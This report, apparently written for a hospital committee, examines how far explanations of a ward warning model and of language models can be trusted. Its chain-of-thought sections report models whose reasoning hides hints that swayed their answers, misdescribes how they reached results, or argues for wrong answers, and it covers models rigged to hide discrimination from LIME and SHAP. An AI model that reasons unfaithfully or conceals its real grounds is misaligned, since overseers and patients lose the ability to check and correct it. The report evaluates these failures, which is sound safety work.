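Explanations of images are harder still to test, because there is no agreement on what should replace a removed part of a scan. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested maps of chest X-rays by keeping only the parts each map ranked highest and measuring how much of the model's prediction remained. The best method scored 0.735. Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions, scored 0.594, below the 0.683 of a random mask. But Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused to the researchers, who advise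 caution with the score. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the maps were unfaithful to the model or the test was unsuitable for these images, so the committee should not treat a good score or a good-looking map as proof that an explanation is accurate.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation that accurately describes what a model has learned should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea.

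"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanations by replacing a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and comparing the new maps with the originals. The largest network tested, Inception v3, recognises objects in photographs and was scrambled in 17 stages. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when the network was completely random.

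In the other test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Small networks memorised these labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, much as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. A doctor shown the outline of a tumour could easily believe that the model had found the tumour, even though the outline came from the picture.

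Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, people could still make out a bird after much of the network had been randomized. But the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the summed gradients by each pixel's brightness, so the picture appears in the map whatever the model does.

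The ward screen could fail in the same way if its software simply listed the patient's three most abnormal readings. Nurses would probably like the list, and it would be wrong only when the model used other information. If the company replaced the model's weights with random numbers and the screen still listed the same three readings, the committee would know that the reasons came from the patient's chart and not from the model.

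Later work has confirmed part of the 2018 result and corrected another part. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weights test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to the scrambling. This fits the original result, since Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images used. It tested models trained to label pictures of two objects by only one of the objects. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed. Guided Backpropagation did fail on ordinary photographs, but those failures do not prove that it ignores the model in every case.

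Researchers still routinely test whether explanations change when a model's weights are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image model designed to be easier to interpret, reports that the model's explanation maps changed greatly under this test. Passing is useful, but it only rules out explanations that do not depend on the model. A method that always picked out the least important input would also pass, because its output would change with the weights.

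### Repeating the explanation

Repeating an explanation takes less work and does not require access to the weights. The researchers can run the explanation software twice on the same patient, or run it again after changing a breathing rate from 28 to 29. If the score barely moves but the top three reasons change, nurses will see different reasons even though the patient's condition has not meaningfully changed.

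A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model. A screen that showed "breathing rate" under every warning would be perfectly stable, even when the model had relied on other measurements. A faithful explanation also has to change when the model's reasons change. If a model added 20 points to the score when lactate reached 4, a patient whose lactate rose from 3.9 to 4.0 should get a new explanation. The researchers should therefore report how often the reasons change when the score does not. If the reasons change when nothing about the patient has, the likely cause is the random sampling in SHAP and LIME software, and a larger sample may fix it.

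Explanations can also become less faithful when the data change more substantially. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that describe a language model's internal activity with a "dictionary" of features learned from sample text. When the model reads another kind of text, such as a different language, it uses internal patterns that the dictionary does not capture well, so the explanations become less faithful even though the model has not changed. Lim and colleagues propose adjusting the dictionary using unlabelled examples of the new text, and report that this matched or beat full retraining.

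The lesson probably applies to the ward study too, although that study uses a different kind of explanation. Even if the company has tested its explanations on patients from other hospitals, the researchers should repeat the tests on patients from this one, as they would for the accuracy of the warnings.

### Comparing explanation methods

If two methods give different reasons for the same warning, at least one of them may be wrong. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

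The interviewees mostly cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

If one method lists breathing rate, lactate and age, and another lists lactate, age and pulse, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared inputs in the same position, so here it is zero.

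They then compared six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models. On the COMPAS criminal justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several of the people tested. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both worked on patches of the image, but two gradient methods that worked on single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

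Even the higher scores can partly reflect chance. For the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven inputs. Any two lists of five from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 60%, and two random lists would average 71%. For a ward model with 12 inputs, two random lists of three would average only 25%. The committee should compare any agreement figure with the one expected by chance.

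Disagreement does not show which explanation is wrong, or even that one is. The methods may address different questions, just as lactate was the main reason with one reference group and breathing rate was with the other. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with or studied machine learning, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose the version of SHAP in the study about two thirds of the time when it was offered, but that preference is not evidence that its explanations of those predictions were accurate.

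Agreement between explanation methods can be just as uninformative, because two methods with similar mathematics may make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, with the developer choosing how much agreement to aim for. Nurses would then see fewer confusing differences between explanations, but the hospital would still have to test whether the shared explanation was right.

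Krishna and colleagues called for better measures to decide between explanations. Researchers have since produced many, but these measures can also disagree, as the example with lactate and breathing rate showed. When explanation methods conflict on the ward, the sensible response is to change the disputed inputs to the model and see which explanation predicts the effect.

### Using models whose reasoning is known

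Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing explanations on a model when they already know how it reaches its outputs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses artificial data for this, so that researchers can remove inputs without creating impossible cases. It also distinguishes the inputs that cause the outcome in the data from the inputs the model uses, which are the only ones that matter for faithfulness.

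Medical studies often test explanations against the first kind of truth. In a 2022 comparison on chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined signs of ten conditions, and the researchers checked how well maps from seven methods matched the outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same signs to provide a benchmark. All seven methods did worse than the benchmark overall. Maps from the best method, Grad-CAM, overlapped with the original outlines 24% less on average than the benchmark radiologists' outlines did, and the gap was largest for small or complicated shapes.

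The model was excellent at telling whether an X-ray contained a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker, scoring 0.969 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Yet the brightest point on the map lay on the device in only about 36% of the X-rays that had one. The map may have misrepresented which part of the image the model used, or the model may have relied on something other than the device. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell which. Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline can show that the map is a poor guide to where the disease is, which is reason enough not to use it for that, but it cannot show whether the map is faithful to the model.

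Planting a fault in a model gives a clearer answer. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* describes such a test using 21,165 chest X-rays. The researchers add artificial marks to images so that a model learns to respond to them, then check whether map methods find the marks. The company could do something similar by training a copy of the ward model to rely on the make of the monitor and checking whether the screen reports it. If the screen doesn't, that would be strong evidence against the method. A success would show that the method can find that fault in that copy, but the real model may have kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

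### Explanations that hide discrimination

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, also used models whose reasons they knew, but to test whether a dishonest developer could hide those reasons. Their three public datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They built models that decided by race alone for the first two datasets and by sex alone for the third. They showed that a developer could make such a model produce harmless-looking explanations while it went on discriminating. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or sex as important for any case in the test data.

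This matters to a committee because the company behind the ward model controls the model and may also control the explanation software. An honest company has no reason to manipulate explanations, and the finding is not evidence that ordinary SHAP explanations are usually deceptive. But the committee cannot accept explanations that show no bias as proof that a model is fair. Work on defences continues, and *SHLIME* (2025) aims to foil attacks of this kind, but a defence against known attacks would not rule out new ones.

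The simplest protection is to check the model's results as well as its explanations. A model that decides by race alone gives everyone in one group one result and everyone else the opposite, so counting the results by race would have exposed it. Milder discrimination is harder to detect this way because groups can differ for legitimate reasons, but the count still uses the model's real decisions on real people.

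### What a partly faithful explanation is good for

Post hoc explanations can still help people find faults in a model, because that work does not require every explanation to be right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. For example, a developer who sees "make of monitor" under a single warning can count the warnings for each make. This takes an afternoon, which is wasted if the explanation was false, but otherwise the count proves a fault that could have harmed patients.

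This defence is sound in that a strange explanation is a good reason to investigate. But several sensible explanations in a row are a poor reason to stop investigating, since the method may have missed a fault or, as Slack and colleagues showed, somebody may have hidden it.

An explanation that may not be faithful is much less useful to the nurse than to the developer. Suppose that one strange explanation in five leads to a real fault. A developer would be willing to check all five. A nurse who acts on all five is misled about four patients, and on a night shift she has no time to find out which four. The hospital could therefore give these explanations to the company's engineers and keep them off the nurses' screen until there is better evidence that they are faithful.

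## Can a language model explain its own results?

A language model can write reasons for its results when asked, without a separate explanation method. Suppose the company replaces the three reasons on the ward screen with a paragraph written by a language model. If the language model receives only the patient's readings and the ward model's score, it can suggest why such a patient might be in danger but cannot explain how the ward model reached that score. If the language model estimates the risk itself, it is explaining its own result, but the explanation may still not match how it reached that result.

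### A stated reason is another output

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and calculates each piece from the text so far. It produces the reasons for an answer in the same way as the answer itself, so the reasons need not describe the calculation that led to the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection.

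An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text written before the answer, can do so because the model calculates the answer partly from that text, but it does not always have an influence. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning text tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, but a model can also keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

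Language models may have some access to their own processes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions and compared their descriptions of their decision-making with what they did. The models learned to describe their decision-making accurately even without being trained to, but much later than they learned the behaviour. A company that adapts a language model for a hospital could therefore stop training when the answers are good but the explanations are still wrong.

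Readers can't be relied on to notice when a language model's explanation supports a wrong answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. GPT-4's arguments raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while two other models' arguments raised it by 0.1 or less. The researchers told the models to be persuasive, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary explanations mislead people. But readers also gave GPT-4's arguments 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so an explanation can seem accurate and still support the wrong answer.

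### How the hint test works

Researchers often test a language model's reasoning by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the hint.
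4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning text that mentions the hint's influence.

If the answer changes to B on 40 of 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 questions do not count because there is no evidence that the hint affected them.

*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter version of this test. It keeps only questions the model answered correctly without the hint, and all its hints are wrong, so a changed answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. The questions are also open-ended, so the hinted answer is hard to guess.

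### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether language models accurately explain their own answers in 2023, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They gave the models example multiple-choice questions, reordered so that the correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

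Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. The hint was disclosed in the reasoning text in only about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

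In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in their reasoning text in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% for hints presented as an answer the model had given before.

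These higher figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. For DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, Young's figure was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the gap may be due to more explicit hints in Young's study, a broader definition of disclosure, or an update to the model between the studies. The counting method alone can also make a large difference. For hints that cited a professor, Young's main method gave a disclosure rate of 53.9%, while another gave 97.3%. The main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the other accepted any reasoning text that matched phrases such as "the professor believes".

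Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A study that reports faithful reasoning is therefore of little help to nurses who see only the final answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for medicine. It reports tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. A wrong hint reduced accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's did in 51% of cases, but Claude still gave the hinted answer to 80% of the questions, so disclosing the hint did not protect it from bad advice. By contrast, placing the correct option in a fixed position, as Turpin and colleagues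 had done, now had little effect.

In another test, the models had to quote the words in the question that each step of their reasoning relied on. When Afolabi and colleagues removed the quoted words, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because a patient's description often contains several signs of the same disease, and a model that relied on the quoted words might still reach the same answer from the remaining signs.

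Outside an experiment, a misleading cue is rarely a sentence attached to the question. A language model may come across it while searching emails or records. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information was either in the user's message or in the result of a search, and the model either read it directly or had to infer it from material such as emails. They calculated how often an answer followed the preference without any statement in the reasoning that it would do so:

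$$\text{undisclosed influence}=\text{share that follow the cue}\times(1-\text{share of those that disclose it})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose it, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow it without disclosing it. In all 15 models, disclosure was less common when the cue came from a search or had to be inferred. The gap in disclosure between messages and searches ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in undisclosed influence by at most 7 points.

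The same thing could plausibly happen on a ward, where a language model that searches a patient's notes might pick up a colleague's guess of "probably anxiety" and give clinical reasons for a low risk score without mentioning the guess. A hospital that tested the model only with hints in the question could easily miss this. The hospital also cannot assume that newer models will be better, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less reliable for monitoring.

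### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model performs so many operations that any readable account has to leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each reasoning text that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their experiments, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

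The researchers also generated many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With a professor's hint and 16 explanations per question, the rate reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hints were hidden in formatting or data labels, generating more explanations made little difference.

The 90% figure could occur even if a single explanation rarely mentions the hint. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time. A nurse who reads one explanation would then have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

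Barez and colleagues also accept that an explanation can leave out some operations, but they require it to include every critical cause. The hint test counts only cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one, so a hint missing from the explanation was usually the decisive cause. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But a committee has good grounds to reject an explanation that omits the main reason for a result, whether it calls the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

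Committees are likely to see protocols that overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how the model worked. Among medical AI papers, 14 out of 35 did so. These counts are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its internal activity. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues report that it used a kind of lookup table, with an entry for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", along with other parts that did arithmetic. But when the researchers asked how it had found the correct answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which works but was not the method it had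 used.

In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that led to 4. Analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that looks for ideas active inside a model before they appear in its text. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the tool measures how each pattern of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words. If the tool found "professor" active while a model answered a medical question, and the model's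 explanation cited only symptoms, researchers would have good reason to investigate.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with one of the researchers. The researchers revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions, so the work has had some outside scrutiny, but this is not independent replication.

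The tool also leaves most of the model unexplained. It looks for concepts that could appear in the text, but most of the processing never takes that form. Because it averages over many contexts, it may also miss what was unusual about one patient. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 article *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Lim and colleagues found that some tools of this kind become less faithful when a model reads unfamiliar text. Internal analysis therefore cannot yet establish that an explanation is complete, though it can prove that one is wrong, as it did for the addition. A hospital that rents a commercial model usually cannot do the analysis, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

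### Results that people can check without an explanation

People may not need to know how AI produced a research finding if they can check the finding itself. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. If a proof passes, the theorem holds however the model found the proof, even if its reasoning text doesn't accurately describe how it did so.

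The program confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a mathematician still has to check that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. A badly chosen definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one. OpenAI has said that the manuscripts without a machine-checked proof could contain errors, so experts have to read those too.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose a university team interviews 40 nurses about the ward warnings and uses a language model to code the transcripts by labelling each passage with a theme. One nurse says, "I always look at the patient first." The model labels this "distrusts the warnings" and explains that she does not act on a warning alone. A colleague might call it ordinary good practice. No program can prove which label is right, because that depends on what the nurse meant and how the team defined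 distrust. The model's explanation does not settle it either, since the model could probably have written an equally sensible one for the other label.

The team can still collect useful evidence. Two people could code a random sample of passages without seeing the model's labels or explanations, which might sway them. The team could then compare the model's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other, preferably theme by theme, because a high overall figure can hide poor results on rare themes. It could also ask some of the nurses whether the labels are fair. These checks would not be proof, because the coders' labels and the model's could reflect the same mistaken assumptions. But the nurses agreed to have their views studied, so the committee has a legitimate interest in whether the study reports them correctly.

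### Prompts and familiar test questions

A check of the coding applies only to the prompt the team tested. WHO's 2026 report raises sensitivity to prompts as a concern. In the interview study, the model might label 60 of 400 passages as distrust when the prompt asks for "distrust of the warnings", and 100 when it asks for "doubts about the warnings". The share would rise from 15% to 25% even though the nurses had said the same things. A team that tried several prompts and kept the one with the most interesting result could mislead its readers without meaning to.

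The team should develop the prompt on a few transcripts, leave it unchanged for the rest, and report how much the results vary with other reasonable wordings. It should also repeat some runs with the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model's answers and explanations can both vary on identical input.

WHO's other concern is that a model may have seen the test questions during training. A high score on a published exam could then reflect memory rather than an ability to handle new cases. Afolabi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that could work out the diagnosis should have chosen this option, but accuracy dropped substantially in every model tested. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models relied on matching patterns. Memorised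 answers or a tendency to avoid unusual options could also explain the drop, so the experiment shows that the original scores overstated the models' ability, but not exactly why.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing a model on unpublished material. The university team could use its own newly coded transcripts instead of a public collection whose labels may have been in the training data.

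### What a study needs to record

The name of a model is not enough for other people to repeat a study, as the two results for DeepSeek-R1 show. Young saved the model's identity, the provider, the time and the full text of each response, and also reported the settings that control randomness. An interview study needs similar records:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and dates of use | A provider can change a model without changing its name |
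| Every prompt in full, including standing instructions and any documents the model searched | Small changes in wording can change the results, and cues in documents may go unmentioned |
| Settings for randomness, length and amount of reasoning | They can change both the answer and the explanation |
| All outputs, including failed and repeated runs | Readers can see whether the researchers selected the best ones |
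| How people or software judged the outputs | Young's two methods gave overall disclosure rates of 69.7% and 82.6% |
| Where the test material came from and whether it was public | The model may have seen it in training |
| Every correction that a person made | Readers need to separate the model's work from the researchers' |

If the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the study exactly, even with perfect records. Other researchers could still check the saved labels against the transcripts if they can see both. Interviews are often confidential, so the protocol should state where the team will keep the transcripts, who may see them, and whether the nurses have agreed to this.

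## Does explainability make AI systems safer and easier to control?

People can control an AI system if they can direct, overrule, correct or stop it, and if they find out in time that they need to. A committee that reviews controllability under China's Measures therefore looks for robustness in unusual conditions, users' power to intervene, continuous monitoring and an emergency plan. Explainability comes under a separate heading, and the ward study could do well on one and badly on the other. Still, it is reasonable to expect explanations to help with control, because it is hard to correct a system without understanding it.

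Explanations could help developers find faults before anyone uses a system, help users notice wrong results, show people when and how to intervene, or help investigators after something has gone wrong. The evidence is strongest for finding faults early and much weaker for helping users notice wrong results, which is the purpose of the three reasons on the ward screen.

### Finding faults before use

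The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk is the standard example of a fault that explainability revealed. But nobody explained the model that caused the most worry. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The most accurate were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

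The asthma fault appeared in a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team showed the rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern in the records was probably real even though they considered asthma a serious risk factor.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew how to fix this, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have learned to send them home. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, and accepted the loss of accuracy.

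This case supports interpretable models more than post hoc explanations. It also suggests an easy check for the ward study, in which researchers could train an interpretable model on the same records and show doctors the rules it learned. A strange rule would be a good reason to look for the same fault in the black box. Finding no strange rules would be weaker evidence that the black box is sound, because two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

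Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on one of the same datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a black box that combined many decision trees. Its curves showed the asthma fault and also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

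The curve for heart rate revealed a different problem, one of robustness, which the AUC did not show. In 91% of the records the heart rate was zero, because the hospitals had entered zero for any rate that was normal or had not been measured. The data contained no rates between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered a healthy rate of 80 would therefore be giving the model a value that was absent from its training data.

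### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

The best-known case in which post hoc explanations helped comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups built models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They usually took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so any feature that distinguished the two sources also distinguished infected patients from the rest. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models to find out what they learned. One of their datasets drew on 112,120 X-rays from a US research hospital and 408 X-rays of infected patients from scientific publications and websites.

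Machine learning models built to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers saw this drop first and then looked for the cause. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, arrows drawn on it, and letters marking the left or right side of the body.

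DeGrave and colleagues confirmed what the maps suggested by swapping the letters between an infected patient's image and an uninfected patient's. In one pair, the swap multiplied the model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by about a million and divided the odds for the infected patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their strongest evidence is that some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray taken almost anywhere. If more men than women were infected at both the training and the test hospitals, a model could do fairly well in external validation by recognising men. Explanations might expose such a fault when external validation missed it.

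Testing the data can also reveal shortcuts, without explaining a model. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), researchers train a network to respond to one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image, and check whether it can tell infected patients from the rest. If it can, the dataset contains that shortcut. They found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in one public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. This method requires someone to think of each shortcut in advance, whereas a saliency map may show one that nobody expected.

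### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that these will help users notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomised trial with 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

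Each clinician was meant to judge two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. About half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
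|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model worsened clinicians' performance far more than the standard model improved it. Clinicians using the biased model did 2.3 points better with explanations than without, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a little, made no difference or made things slightly worse. The trial is still fairly good evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased model, because even a 7.2-point improvement would have left a substantial part of the harm.

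The trial used written cases, so clinicians might behave differently with a real patient. It also tested only explanations of images, and a list of readings, like the one on the ward screen, might be easier to check. An explanation can fail because it does not show the bias, or because the clinician sees the bias but does not recognise it as a problem. A hospital would need to know which had happened, since training staff could help only with the second.

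More recent evidence on medical images suggests the same but is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

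Some of the other studies did not measure whether explanations improve safety or control. The review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave one kind of saliency map high ratings for trust and understandability. Those ratings would be encouraging only if clinicians trusted the model less when it was wrong, which an opinion survey cannot show.

Explanations have also produced clear gains, such as the one reported in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024). But the researchers acknowledge that they included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. A participant who accepted all the advice without reading the explanations would have got everything right. The study therefore can't show whether the explanations improved people's judgement or made them more willing to agree.

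Making hospital staff more willing to agree with an AI system would be dangerous, because people already tend to follow wrong advice. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma et al., 2023) describes a study in which incorrect AI advice made radiologists at every level of expertise worse at reading mammograms, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. An explanation can counteract this automation bias only if the user stops to examine it, which a nurse who relies on the system's score because she is busy probably won't do.

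A system's explanations may also be more reliable for some cases than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) examined a system that assesses how skilfully surgeons handle a needle. At one hospital, its explanations were more reliable for surgeons operating on prostates in one size range than in another, with scores of 0.54 and 0.47. There was no difference at a second hospital, and the difference was reversed at a third. Someone who had learned at the first hospital when to trust the explanations would therefore misjudge them at the third.

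The ward researchers could test whether explanations help nurses by adapting a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). In that study, doctors chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw an explanation. For ten cases, its researchers scrambled the explanation by pairing inputs with the wrong contributions, without telling the doctors. The ward researchers could do the same with simulated patients and tell the nurses afterwards. If nurses made the same decisions with the same confidence whether the explanations were real or scrambled, the real explanations would not be helping them.

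### Knowing when and how to intervene

An explanation can help a nurse even if it doesn't make her a better judge of the model. Suppose the ward screen lists "oxygen level 70%" as the reason for a warning, and she finds the patient chatting comfortably with the sensor hanging off his finger. She puts it back and the next score is normal. The explanation helped her find the problem, but a screen that simply displayed the latest readings would have done so too, without any claim about why the model gave the warning.

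Often the user mainly needs to know what to do when a warning appears. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including what decision the tool changes, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable when it fails. None of them is about explaining an individual result. The guide does say that "predicts deterioration" is too vague a purpose, and that a tool isn't ready if nobody can say what staff should do differently when its output appears. The ward protocol would fail this test because staff just "decide what to do".

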